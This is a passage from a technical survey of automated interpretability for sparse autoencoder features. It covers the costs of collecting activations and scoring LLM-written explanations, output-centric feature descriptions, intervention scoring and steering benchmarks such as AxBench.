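Each list entry includes the token's position in the text, so the program can find the snippet later. Dividing the final count by the number of tokens gives the feature density. Step 4 gives every activation the same chance of being sampled, even though nobody knows in advance how often the feature will fire.

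The strongest-activations list needs few changes. If the text is in random order and the feature fires *n* times, the expected number of insertions is about

$$k\left(1 + \ln\frac{n}{k}\right)$$

For a list of 20 and a feature that fires 10,000 times, this is about 144. The other 9,856 activations cost one comparison each.

The histogram is slightly awkward to build because dashboards divide the range between zero and the feature's highest activation, which is unknown until the end. One solution is to count activations in many narrow intervals with fixed boundaries and merge the intervals afterwards. The random sample will consist mostly of weak activations, since those are the most common, so a dashboard that shows examples from every part of the range needs a small separate sample for each interval.

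Zero activations don't affect any of these records, so they needn't be stored. Paulo and colleagues used SAEs with fewer than 60 active features per token, while the three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues averaged fewer than 300. The table compares the options for a million features and 10 million tokens.

| What the program keeps | Number of activations | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation, at 2 bytes | 10 trillion | 20 terabytes |
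| Nonzero activations, 300 per token, at 10 bytes | 3 billion | 30 gigabytes |
| Nonzero activations, 60 per token, at 10 bytes | 600 million | 6 gigabytes |
| Only the running records, with 20 top and 200 random examples per feature | up to 220 million | about 1.5 gigabytes |

Each nonzero activation takes more space than a value in the full table because it must be stored with its feature and token, but the full table is still over 600 times as large as the sparse one. The running records take the least space, but getting a different kind of example later means running everything again. Storing the text as well takes more space than storing only the positions. With 32 tokens per snippet and the feature's activation on each, the finished examples take up to 42 gigabytes.

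Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes a similar procedure for millions of features and 100 million tokens. The team first ran it as a single job, which soon became too slow. They then split both the text and the dictionary, so that each job handled one slice of the features on one slice of the text and kept the *K* strongest activations and 10 × *K* random ones. The jobs read the language model's activations from storage instead of running the model again.

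A second round of jobs merges the results for each feature. This gives the correct top *K* for the whole text, because any activation among the *K* strongest overall is also among the *K* strongest in its own slice, so the first round will have kept it. Merging the random samples takes more care, because a slice where the feature fired 1,000 times should contribute more examples than one where it fired ten times.

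Collecting the activations on the text around each example was the slow part. A dashboard also shows how the feature fires on neighbouring tokens, and the chosen examples are scattered at random across the dataset, so a job handling one group of features could not easily read only the data it needed. Anthropic solved this with another pass over the text, which copies the relevant activations into a separate file for each group.

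For the output side of the dashboard, the GPU in the earlier example can compute the logit weights of a million features in about 10 seconds, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Saving all of them would take 256 gigabytes, so it makes sense to keep only the highest and lowest few for each feature. Ablation takes much more compute, because the later layers have to process each passage again for each feature. With 20 passages of 128 tokens per feature, that is 2.56 billion tokens, or 256 times the text in the original run.

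### Features that are too rare for the sample

These costs assume that the text contains enough examples of each feature firing. For some of its dashboards, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. The table shows how often a feature is expected to fire in a sample of that size and in two larger ones.

| Feature density | 3.1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
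|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 315 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 31 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |

A feature with a density of one in a million fires about three times in the smallest sample. Its "top-activating examples" are all the examples it has, and they may come from a single document, because many features fire repeatedly once their subject comes up. Three snippets from one article about beekeeping can't show whether the feature responds to bees, to that author's style or to a phrase the article repeats. If the explainer uses all three, the scorer has none left to test the explanation on.

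Paulo and colleagues found that in their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features each, 30 percent of the features in an average layer fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text. That includes the 15 percent that never fired. Two hundred activations are enough for the 40 snippets the explainer reads and the 100 used for testing, but many features that fired less often can't supply both.

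The shortage of activations depends on both the text and the dictionary. On a collection closer to the SAEs' training text, the share of features with fewer than 200 activations fell from 30 to 15 percent. In a smaller dictionary of 16,000 features, only about 10 percent had fewer than 200 on the original web text. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its training data. If so, switching to better-matched text takes less computation than adding more text, at least for people who know what the SAE was trained on.

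More text does help with features that are rare everywhere. A feature that activates on one in a million tokens will activate 200 times on average in 200 million tokens, which the GPU in the earlier example would take about 13 hours to process. That is practical for an 8-billion-parameter model, but much less so for a model hundreds of times larger.

In the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65 percent of the features are dead, so leaving them out would cut the cost of explanations by almost two thirds. Some of them may just fire rarely, though. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37 percent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, if its activations are independent.

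### The price of an explanation

Paulo and colleagues compared the cost of scoring methods using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive commercial one. The costs below are for 100,000 features with 100 snippets each, at the token prices of the time.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 (with a small embedding model) | – |
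| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The table covers only scoring. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing the explanations at $200 per million features, which seems too low. Detection uses 17,000 input tokens and 240 output tokens per feature, so scoring 100,000 features takes 1.72 billion tokens and costs $588, or about 34 cents per million tokens. The other Llama prices in the table imply the same rate. To write an explanation, the model reads 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens. At that rate, the snippets alone cost nearly $440 for a million features.

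The real cost would be higher still, because each prompt also contains instructions and a list of activations. In the 2024 version of the pipeline, EleutherAI counted about 400 tokens that were identical in every explainer prompt. Adding these would bring the total to about $570. A cost of $200 would require a rate of about 12 cents per million tokens or a much shorter prompt. EleutherAI had earlier quoted $160 per million features for GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, with prompts of about 960 tokens, so the later figure may be based on similar assumptions.

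The error barely changes the total budget. At Llama's prices, explaining 100,000 features costs at least $44, while scoring them with both detection and fuzzing costs $1,264.

### Why scoring costs more

The explainer receives a feature's examples once, but the scorer receives the same instructions again with every batch of snippets. Of the 17,000 input tokens for detection, 11,900 are repeated text that a provider could cache, meaning store and reuse. Paulo and colleagues did not include this saving in their prices. If cached tokens were free, detection would cost about $180 per 100,000 features instead of $588. Providers usually charge for cached tokens, so the real saving would be smaller.

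Simulation costs more because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. The cheaper version gets all of a snippet's predictions in one pass, but it needs the probabilities the scorer assigns to tokens in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues note that companies selling access to the best closed models don't provide those probabilities. An outside researcher using Claude therefore couldn't get the $31,500 price and would have to pay $219,100 for the token-by-token version.

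The cost comparison also depends on which model does the scoring. Claude and Llama gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing Llama's price for the first two methods with Claude's price for simulation. On that basis, simulation costs at least 50 times as much as detection.

Published totals can be low because they include very little testing. EleutherAI reported in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its price list gives $3,400 per million features for explanations and $2,540 for scoring them by detection or fuzzing, or about $8,900 for 1.5 million features. But the scoring price covers only five snippets per feature. With 100 snippets, the total would be about $81,000.

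EleutherAI also timed explanation and scoring on one workstation GPU running a compressed version of Llama 3 70B. Generating an explanation took 3.1 seconds, and scoring a batch of five test snippets took 4.3 seconds. If the GPU handled one request at a time, a million explanations would take 36 days, and scoring each on 100 snippets would take 2.7 years. Processing many requests at once would shorten this considerably, but scoring would still take far longer than the 40-minute run that collected the activations.

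In a later project, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used EleutherAI's method with GPT-4.1 to label 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the explainer 40 examples per feature and used 100 snippets each for detection and fuzzing scores. The explanations cost about $5 and the scores about $45. At the same rate, a million features would cost about $9,300 to explain and $83,000 to score. If the scores took as many tokens as in the table, Andrylie and colleagues paid about $2.25 per million tokens, nearly seven times the Llama rate. That would account for most of the difference from Paulo and colleagues' prices.

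Because token prices change quickly, the token counts are more useful for planning than the dollar figures. If input and output tokens both cost *p* dollars per million, a million explanations cost about 1,700*p* dollars, and detection on 100 snippets for each costs about 17,000*p* dollars. Lower token prices reduce both by the same proportion, so detection remains the more expensive part.

### Replacing a layer with its explanations

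The most demanding use of explanations is to replace a layer's real activations with the ones its explanations predict and see how well the model still works, which would measure how much of the layer the explanations account for. In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 features on a single context of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000. The explaining model would have to predict every feature's activation at every token, or about 410 million predictions, and a serious test would need many contexts.

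The estimate works out at $30 to $60 per million predictions. If the snippets in the price table contain 32 tokens each, token-by-token simulation with Llama would cost about $24,000 for the same 4,096 tokens. That is far more than the few hundred dollars we might expect from Llama's price of 34 cents per million tokens, which is roughly a hundredth of the estimated price per million predictions. The token-by-token method processes about 170 tokens of prompt and output for each activation it predicts, while the 2023 estimate appears to count only one. The all-at-once version would cost about $4,600.

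Testing for rare false alarms is also expensive, even with detection. Showing that an explanation wrongly matches fewer than one in 10,000 silent snippets requires testing 30,000 of them. At Llama's prices, that would cost about $1.76 per feature, or $176,000 for 100,000 features. The standard test with 100 snippets costs $588 for the same number of features.

### OpenAI's 16 million GPT-4 features

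Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million features, of which nearly 15 million were alive. At the Llama prices above, explaining the live features would cost at least $6,500, and scoring them by detection and fuzzing would add about $188,000. OpenAI's established method, simulation with GPT-4, was far more expensive.

OpenAI published a viewer for this dictionary and for its GPT-2 Small dictionaries. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) shows examples from it, including a feature that OpenAI describes as "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed", which fires in a passage on imperfect churches and in another on software that "has warts". But OpenAI also reports that many features fire with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to their apparent concept. A complete set of explanations would therefore include many for features that no short phrase describes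 well.

To test explanations cheaply, Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, or N2G, a method that writes explanations as patterns of tokens instead of sentences. They tested it on their GPT-2 Small dictionaries. N2G starts with up to 16 texts that activate a feature and does the following for each:

1. Remove tokens from the beginning until only the shortest ending that still activates the feature remains. The activation must keep at least half its original strength.
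2. Replace each remaining token with a meaningless padding token. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which matches anything.
3. Add a padding token at the beginning to check whether the feature depends on the pattern's position in the text.

For example, suppose a feature fires at the end of "The coach said they won't ever stop". The shortest ending that still makes it fire might be "won't ever stop". If the feature still fires without "ever" but not without "won't", the pattern is "won't", then any token, then "stop". The full explanation is the collection of such patterns from all the texts.

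A program can check these patterns against any amount of text without a language model, so measuring false alarms takes little compute. For one feature, 97 percent of the matches were correct (the precision), and the patterns covered 56 percent of the feature's activations (the recall). For another, precision was 6 percent and recall was 5 percent. On average, features were easier to explain this way in dictionaries that had more features and fewer active on each token.

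N2G also let Gao and colleagues replace a layer's output in GPT-2 Small with one rebuilt from explanations. They predicted the feature activations from N2G's patterns, rebuilt the output from those predictions, and measured the model's performance. The patterns explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens did, and larger, sparser dictionaries did better.

N2G saves compute but captures only very simple patterns, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A list of token patterns could not express the idea of being flawed, and in GPT-4 the group tended to find more complex features, such as ones that respond to the same concept in several languages or to algebraic rings. N2G also has to run the original model on many shortened and altered texts. That takes little compute for GPT-2 Small, but for GPT-4 it could use up much of the saving.

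Sixteen million features may also be far too few. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through the SAE, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of its compute. OpenAI thinks mapping all of a frontier model's concepts may take billions or trillions of features. At Llama's prices, detection for a billion features would cost $5.9 million. The encoder for a billion features would also need about 500 times as many operations per token as an entire 8-billion-parameter model, assuming a vector of width 4,096.

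### Labelling only some of the features

The number of publicly available features has also kept growing. By 2026, Neuronpedia listed SAEs for models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Using detection to score one explanation for each of the site's 50 million searchable features and other directions would cost about $290,000 at the Llama price, or $2.75 million at the Claude 3.5 Sonnet price.

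Most projects need only a small part of a dictionary, so it is cheaper to choose features before explaining them. Andrylie and colleagues started with about two million features across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Using only activations, they measured how often each feature fired in 15 languages and kept 540 that were specific to one language. Labelling all two million at the rate they paid would have cost about $185,000 instead of $50. Examples of the features they kept were also unusually easy to find, because each feature had to fire on more than 10 percent of the tokens in its language.

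Another way to choose features is to start from something the model does. Gao and colleagues wrote a prompt, picked some next tokens of interest, and used gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to those tokens' scores. They then inspected the features with the largest contributions. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 131,000 features, this quickly led them to one for profanity, and setting it to negative values made the model swear much less.

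Some features can be explained without a language model because they respond to particular tokens regardless of context. To find them, EleutherAI selected features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80 percent of their activations, then put each of those tokens in a sequence with 19 random ones. If a feature still fires in nearly all of these sequences, a list of its tokens is a good explanation. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers passed this test. EleutherAI also looked for features that respond to a token's position in the text, but these made up less than 0.1 percent of any layer, so removing them saves almost nothing.

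Paulo and colleagues suggest saving money on scoring in a similar way, by using the embedding score to separate good explanations from bad ones and then refining the bad ones. Computing the embedding score for 100,000 features would cost $50, and fuzzing only the worst fifth would cost $135. The total, $185, is just over a quarter of the cost of fuzzing all of them. But the embedding score agreed only weakly with human ratings, so some bad explanations would score too well to be selected for fuzzing.

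When there are only a few features to explain, the run over the text uses the most compute, since it takes nearly as much for ten features as for a million. *From Input to Output* (2026) makes this point about methods that scan a large corpus, and introduces an agent that instead tests chosen features on short pieces of text. Computing only a few features is also harder in a TopK SAE, because we have to compute every feature to find out whether one of them is among the *k* largest, whereas with ReLU or JumpReLU we can compute one feature's activation from its own row of the encoder. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold can replace the TopK rule after training, though with ordinary TopK training it works equally well only if it lets through fewer features than the SAE was trained to use.

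## Explaining features by their effect on the output

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test whether an explanation predicts where a feature fires. A feature also affects what the model writes next, and an explanation based on activating text may not cover that effect. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested whether the explanations Claude had written for their one-layer model also predicted this effect. Claude read an explanation and a token, and judged whether the feature should make that token more likely to come next. The feature strongly promoted half of the tokens and the other half were random, so guessing would get 50 percent right. Claude got 74 percent right with explanations of features and 58 percent with explanations of neurons.

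A scorer that was given the answer for 48 percent of the tokens and guessed the rest would also get 74 percent, so the explanations contain some information about the output but leave out a lot of it. The score is probably inflated, because Claude had seen some of each feature's promoted tokens when it wrote the explanation, although not the ones in the test. The model being studied also has only one layer, so its features act on the output almost directly. The researchers could interpret every feature they found both by what it fires on and by what it makes more likely. The base64 features, for example, fire on base64 text and make more of it likely. In a deeper model, other layers come between a feature and the output, and the two interpretations can differ.

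### A feature with no simple input pattern

Paulo and colleagues give the example of feature 157 in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. When this feature is active, the model produces words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple theme. The feature's detection score was 0.6, not much better than chance.

The feature follows a rule, firing where a word related to reputation is likely to come next. One word is enough to describe its effect on the output, but a scorer could apply the rule only by working out what the model is about to predict, which is much harder than recognising a topic.

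Paulo and colleagues define an *output feature* as one that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in natural language. They expect that in more capable models, the computation leading up to a feature will often be too complicated to describe, while its effect may stay simple. People also need evidence about effects for steering, which means changing a feature's activation to control what the model writes. Huang and colleagues had already found that explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons were a poor guide to the effects of changing those neurons.

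### Intervention scoring

To score explanations of effects, Paulo and colleagues reverse the usual test. A scorer reads text that the model wrote while the feature was artificially strong, and the score measures how much more probable this text makes the explanation. For an explanation *z*, the intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

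Here *x* is a prompt, *g* is a normal continuation of it, *i* is a continuation generated under the intervention, and *p* is the probability the scorer assigns to the explanation given the continuation. If the scorer assigns the explanation "reputation" a probability of 0.03 given *i* and 0.002 given *g*, that prompt contributes ln 15, or about 2.7.

The strength of the intervention has to be the same for every feature in a comparison. A strong enough push in almost any direction can make a model repeat one word, and an explanation that names the word would then get an excellent score, whatever the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues define strength as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's normal predictions for the next token and its altered ones:

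$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{normal}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{altered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

For each feature, they searched for the increase in activation that brought σ to within about 10 percent of a chosen value.

The explanations were also based on output evidence. The explainer received ten prompts, each cut off at the first token on which the feature fires. It also received a list of the next tokens whose probabilities rose most under the intervention. The scorer then read continuations of up to eight tokens for 30 other prompts. The explainer and scorer were both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model.

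Two controls support the score. Features from an SAE with random weights scored lower than real features, especially under stronger interventions. Real features also scored lower when the researchers shuffled their explanations. The score therefore depends on both the feature and whether the explanation was written for it. Real features scored higher in later layers, which are closer to the output, while random features scored poorly even there.

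In layer 32, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores on average, so the fuzzing score is almost no help in finding features whose effects are easy to describe. Many features that a pipeline based on activating text would leave unexplained had effects that were easy to explain. The two scores rated separate explanations of each feature, so the result doesn't mean that good explanations of inputs predict the wrong effects. In the early layers, where nearly all intervention scores were low, there was little relation between the scores.

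### Writing descriptions from promoted tokens

One feature fires on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use it to argue that a description needs both sides, since the feature apparently promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), they compared three kinds of evidence for the explainer, GPT-4o mini:

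- **MaxAct** uses the text that activates the feature most strongly.
- **VocabProj** uses the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest.
- **TokenChange** amplifies the feature on 32 random snippets and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

VocabProj takes one matrix multiplication per feature, and TokenChange takes two short runs of the model, so neither requires searching a large body of text.

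In the input-side test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five by any amount. This makes the test lenient, though a description failed if the feature activated on none of the ten sentences.

To test the description against the feature's effect on the output, the researchers let the model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" while they amplified the feature, then did the same with two random features. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. As in intervention scoring, the researchers matched the strength of the interventions by how much they changed the next-token predictions.

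For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (the vector that each layer adds to and passes on), the judge picked correctly for 49.2 percent of MaxAct descriptions, 56.5 percent of VocabProj descriptions and 54.9 percent of TokenChange descriptions. After correcting for guessing, MaxAct descriptions, which are based on activating text, identified the effect for about 24 percent of features, and VocabProj descriptions did so for 35 percent. The best combinations of methods reached about 66 percent, or 49 percent after the same correction. Effects were harder to identify for features of the MLP (the part of each layer that contains the neurons), where the best results were 45 to 50 percent.

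Activating text was usually the best single source on the input test, but adding output evidence improved the results. For residual-stream features, the pass rate was 56.6 percent with MaxAct alone and about 67 percent when the explainer also received the tokens from either VocabProj or TokenChange. VocabProj and TokenChange together, without activating text, reached 53.1 percent, only 3.5 points below MaxAct alone, so they are a reasonable substitute when searching for activating text is impractical.

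How the descriptions were combined also mattered. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once worked better on the input test, while joining the separately written descriptions worked better on the output test. Asking a model to merge the descriptions into one summary did worse on both. A single short phrase may therefore be the wrong format for describing both what activates a feature and how it affects the output.

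Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

*From Input to Output* reports a larger mismatch. The input and output meanings were not equivalent for 70.7 percent of the features for which its agent found reliable interpretations of both. The two figures depend on how strictly "similar" and "equivalent" are defined, but both put the mismatch at more than half of the features. The agent also beat TokenChange by 38.9 percentage points on its output test, so some effects that look obscure may become clear with better investigation.

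A feature's effect on the output can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and, for each one, had a language model write 150 sentences based on descriptions of the feature's effect on the output. They also made 1,450 random combinations of the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. Of the residual-stream features, 62 percent activated on at least one of these prompts, compared with only 9 percent of the MLP features. Most of the features that activated did so on a prompt containing just a start-of-text marker and one promoted or suppressed token. Such a prompt is unlike ordinary text, so these features may still be inactive on ordinary text.

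These methods can't describe everything a feature does. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text, for example, may not promote any particular words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also didn't separate promoted concepts from suppressed ones, and they describe their output test as fairly noisy.

### "Say 8"

Neuronpedia adopted a combined method in June 2025. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a prompt that gives the explainer the top-activating tokens, the tokens the feature promotes most, and a separate list of the tokens that came right after the top activations. If this last list has a pattern, the explanation is "say" followed by the pattern.

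The examples come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The old method described one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens that feature promotes are all cities, and the new explanation is "cities". Another feature had the label "citation numbers", even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanation. In every example, the token after the strongest activation was "8", so the new method called the feature "say 8".

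The label in the "8" example is uncertain because it rests entirely on what came next in the text. The feature's top logit weights had nothing to do with the number 8. The feature may promote "8" through later layers, which logit weights don't capture, or it may fire before an "8" for some other reason. Removing the feature and checking how the probability of "8" changes would help distinguish these two possibilities.

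Lin reports examples but no scores. The explanations are deliberately short and rely heavily on lists of isolated tokens, so Lin warns that they may miss subtle patterns spread over longer texts. Neuronpedia used the method for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B and shows the results by default in its attribution graphs, diagrams that trace how features lead to a model's next token. Labels about output are a sensible default because readers of these graphs need to know what each feature contributes to the next step.

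### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (January 2026) use weights to explain features. They compare a feature's encoder weights with each input token's vector to see which tokens would activate it, and use its logit weights to see which tokens it promotes. They call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and its weights are concentrated on a few tokens.

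By this standard, about 24 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B counted as semantic based on their logit weights. The other three quarters may still be meaningful. The spelling criterion favours features that promote variants of one word, such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust", so a feature that promotes the names of cities would probably fail it. The percentages also depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

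The pattern across layers is more robust, as it changed little with different cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers promoted a coherent set of tokens, but over half did in the last layer. An output label based on an early feature's logit weights would therefore usually be noise. Many early features had encoder weights tuned to particular input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. In Gemma, which uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, both methods found the most semantic features near the beginning and end of the model.

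Liu and Deng confirmed that the logit weights predict real effects. They removed semantic features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features that fired at the same position and had directions of the same length.

Other features affect attention, either by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to or by making later tokens more likely to attend to the feature's own token. Neither the text that activates a feature nor a list of the tokens it promotes would reveal these roles. Liu and Deng found candidates for both by multiplying feature directions by the weights of the next attention layer. Measured by the median in each test, removing candidates of the first type changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing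 comparable features, and removing candidates of the second type changed it 9 to 37 times as much. These results show that the weights can identify such features, but not what information the features help to move.

### From a label to steering

If a label describes a feature's effect, amplifying the feature should make the model write about the concept in the label. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests this for 500 Neuronpedia labels at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. It also tests whether each feature can detect the concept in its label.

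For detection, GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept. The texts without it included hard cases, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers added the feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

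$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/n + 1/f}$$

If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
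| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier trained on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The labelled features did badly on both tasks. Steered answers scored 0.165 on average. An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so at most about one steered answer in six avoided a zero. On detection, the features did much worse than a classifier that only counts words.

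The labels caused much of the failure on detection. When the researchers ignored them and chose whichever feature best separated 144 example texts, the AUROC on new texts rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good detector for a concept, but it wasn't the feature whose label matched. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and they attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor performance to this.

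However, better detection didn't lead to better steering. The features chosen from examples scored slightly lower, at 0.157. The linear classifier was among the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering, so this problem isn't limited to SAEs. A direction that recognises a concept very well may not be the one the model uses to write about it.

### Replies to AxBench

Several replies argue that SAEs steer better with the right features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) proposes an *output score*, which measures whether amplifying a feature promotes the tokens with its highest logit weights. Removing features with low output scores increased average steering success, even in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The baseline removed the same number of random features. *From Input to Output* reports that its agent chose better steering features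 for AxBench than this filter did.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked how well the share of tokens on which the feature fires predicts whether a post has the tag. They then removed features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but still worse than prompting. When they used a random sample of 100 Neuronpedia labels instead, they reproduced the original weak result.

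Some of this improvement comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. The LoRA figure isn't directly comparable because it came from AxBench's concepts. But easier concepts alone don't explain why the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept.

The choice of features also mattered, since those Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so a close match with human-assigned tags was already a fairly good sign that a feature could steer the model. This is encouraging for labels based on input, but only for the best 50 matches from each forum. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful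 for checking labels than for everyday control.

For whole SAEs, the link between interpretability and steering is weak. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked SAEs by the interpretability of their features and by steering performance, and found a Kendall correlation of about 0.30 between the two rankings. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. The link was strongest for SAEs with few active features per token and sometimes reversed for those with many.

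Looking for a single best feature may also be a mistake. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activations best track a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Features with directions close to that of a classifier for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, perhaps because the dictionary had split one concept among them. A label for one of these features covers only part of what someone would need to change to steer the behaviour.

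### Effects that change with the context

A short output label is accurate only if a feature does roughly the same thing each time it fires. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. If the feature's effect varied only in size, these changes would lie along a single line, but they rarely did in any SAE type tested.

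The features with the most regular effects were tied to fixed information, such as a fact, though even these usually had effects in several directions. Features for context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a name from earlier in a text would promote a different name in each text. Averaging over many prompts, as TokenChange does, could cancel out much of this effect, and the remaining tokens might suggest a label that fits none of the cases.

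## Why explanations miss, and methods that write better ones

An explanation can fail because the explainer described the feature badly or because the feature is hard to describe. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Kseniya Parkhamchuk and Jack Payne checked delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and reported that 19 explanations failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates a feature, though the feature is better explained by its effect on the output. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria themselves, and some, such as a limit of one or two short sentences, are partly a matter of taste.

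### How explanations go wrong

An explanation is too broad if it covers text on which the feature does not activate. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". As with neurons, the explainer needs counterexamples to correct this, and the top examples contain none.

An explanation can also be too narrow. Delphi described one feature as "The phrase 'so far'", but the feature also fires on "thus far" and "to date". Examples with weaker activations can reveal the missing cases, though they sometimes hide the main pattern.

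Some explanations are invented. Delphi attributed another feature to the preposition "on", when the feature responds to nouns related to television. The two often appear together, so more examples of the same kind might not have helped, but a sentence containing only one of them would have.

Finally, some features may have no accurate short description. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped 27 features by how much of their activation fell on their single most common token. The best explanation from any method scored 91.6 percent on average for features where that share was at least half, and 76.7 percent where it was below a tenth. These two groups had five features each, and a low score doesn't prove that no good description exists. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports a feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers until an agent ran experiments on it and found that it fires on tokens that represent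 conceptual parallelism.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) divides each explanation into components to allow for features with several unrelated meanings, and reports that this improves explanation quality. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) goes further and writes explanations in a structured language, much as Huang and colleagues wanted for neurons.

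### Feature absorption

A label can name the right concept and still fail on some cases because of how the SAE divides concepts among features. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but training favors activating only one.

Let **s** and **t** be the two features' directions, perpendicular and of length one, and suppose the model's activity on "short" is **s** + **t**. If both features fire with an activation of 1, the penalty on activity is 2λ. But the "short" feature could instead learn the combined direction

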